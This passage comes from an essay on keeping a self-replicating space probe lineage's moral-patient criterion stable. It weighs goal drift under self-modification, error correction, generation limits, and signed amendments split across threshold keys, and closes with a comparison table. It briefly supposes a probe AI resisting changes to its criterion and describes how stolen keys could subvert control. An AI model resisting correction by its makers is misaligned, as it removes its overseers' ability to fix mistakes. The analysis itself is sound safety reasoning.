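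The goals of a complex society, however, may come from many interacting parts, with no single place where anyone could set them permanently. Software is easier to change than a brain, so values might drift faster than they do among people. Tomasik also quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI system that does not prove its changes correct is practically certain to fail somewhere in a billion successive self-modifications. Such proofs look very difficult for systems that learn, and competition could push AI systems to improve themselves before checking the changes. Tomasik leans towards thinking lasting goal preservation is "pretty hard" and expects values to drift a great deal before anyone achieves it.

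A probe lineage avoids some of these problems because its makers need to preserve only one rule, not the values of a whole society, and can build probes that don't improve themselves. Keeping the criterion in 99 per cent of lineages through a billion self-modifications would require a failure rate below about one in 100 billion per modification. Through 10,000 copyings, a rate of one in a million per copying would be enough.

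Tomasik quotes Hanson's suggestion that designers might keep an AI system's values in small modules, store them redundantly and insulate them from changes elsewhere in the system. Hanson thinks this would greatly reduce internal drift, but that competition would still change the values. The population models give the same result for probes.

### Correcting a mistaken criterion

These safeguards would preserve a mistaken criterion as well as a sound one. If the criterion's two sentences wrongly exclude beings that suffer but cannot act, a lineage that copies the sentences perfectly could destroy such beings for ten million years. The makers might therefore want a way to amend the criterion after launch.

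A digital signature would let probes recognise genuine amendments. The makers keep a secret key and give every probe a matching public key. They compute a signature from the secret key and the text of an amendment, and a probe checks it with the public key. The public key gives no practical way to forge a signature. If a probe's copy of the public key were randomly damaged, the probe would reject genuine amendments but would almost never accept a false one.

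If the frontier were 10,000 light years away and advancing 5 light years every 1,050 years, an amendment would reach it after about ten more generations of probes. In the meantime, neighbouring probes might hold different versions, so each amendment would need a number, and probes would accept only amendments numbered higher than the one they held. A thief with the secret key could then send a false amendment with the highest possible number and block all later corrections.

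The makers could divide the power to amend the criterion among five keys and require any three. If each key has an independent 10 per cent chance of being stolen, there is a 0.9 per cent chance that a thief obtains at least three. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost, there is also a 0.9 per cent chance that fewer than three remain. But over a million years, the makers would probably have to replace the keys many times, and someone might find a way to forge signatures. The people or machines that hold the keys may also change their values. They could then send a worse criterion with a valid signature, and the probes would adopt it.

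The makers could reduce this danger by allowing only amendments that add to the class of moral patients. A thief could not then remove protection from the mats' moon. But he could still halt the lineage by declaring every rock a patient, and the makers could never correct a criterion that was too broad.

In Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter suggest a much wider channel, through which the makers could send a probe an entire upgraded AI. The new AI could restore the original reading of the criterion if the probe's had degraded, or correct mistakes that no change of wording could fix. But a false transmission could replace everything in the probe that judges whether something is a moral patient.

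A probe that values its present criterion for its own sake would resist any change to it. The makers could instead give it the goal of following the latest validly signed criterion, but then whoever controls the signing keys controls what the probe protects.

The table compares the safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes and hashes | Damage to the description | Some memory and power | Wear in the reader; selection |
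| Fixed weights | Learning by a single probe | Cannot learn about new organisms | Ageing circuits; redesign of offspring |
| Generation limit | Build-up of losses beyond a set depth | Short reach; protection ends with the lineage | A broken counter |
| Replication tied to the criterion | Damage to the text; reader faults and selection where test cases apply | Some sound probes fail | Unforeseen organisms; conduct outside tests |
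| External description | Inherited copying errors; redesign of the stored plan | A permanent transmitter | Wear in the reader; false broadcasts |
| Direct launch | Build-up of faults over generations; selection if probes never reproduce | Days of the Sun's output; very long flights | Ageing in flight; changes at the site |
| Checking by neighbours | Isolated faults and redesigns | Transmitters, time and material | A changed majority; selection against policing |
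| Signed amendments | None of the four routes; allows correction of the makers' mistakes | Secure keys for as long as the lineage lasts | Stolen keys; changed values among those who hold them |
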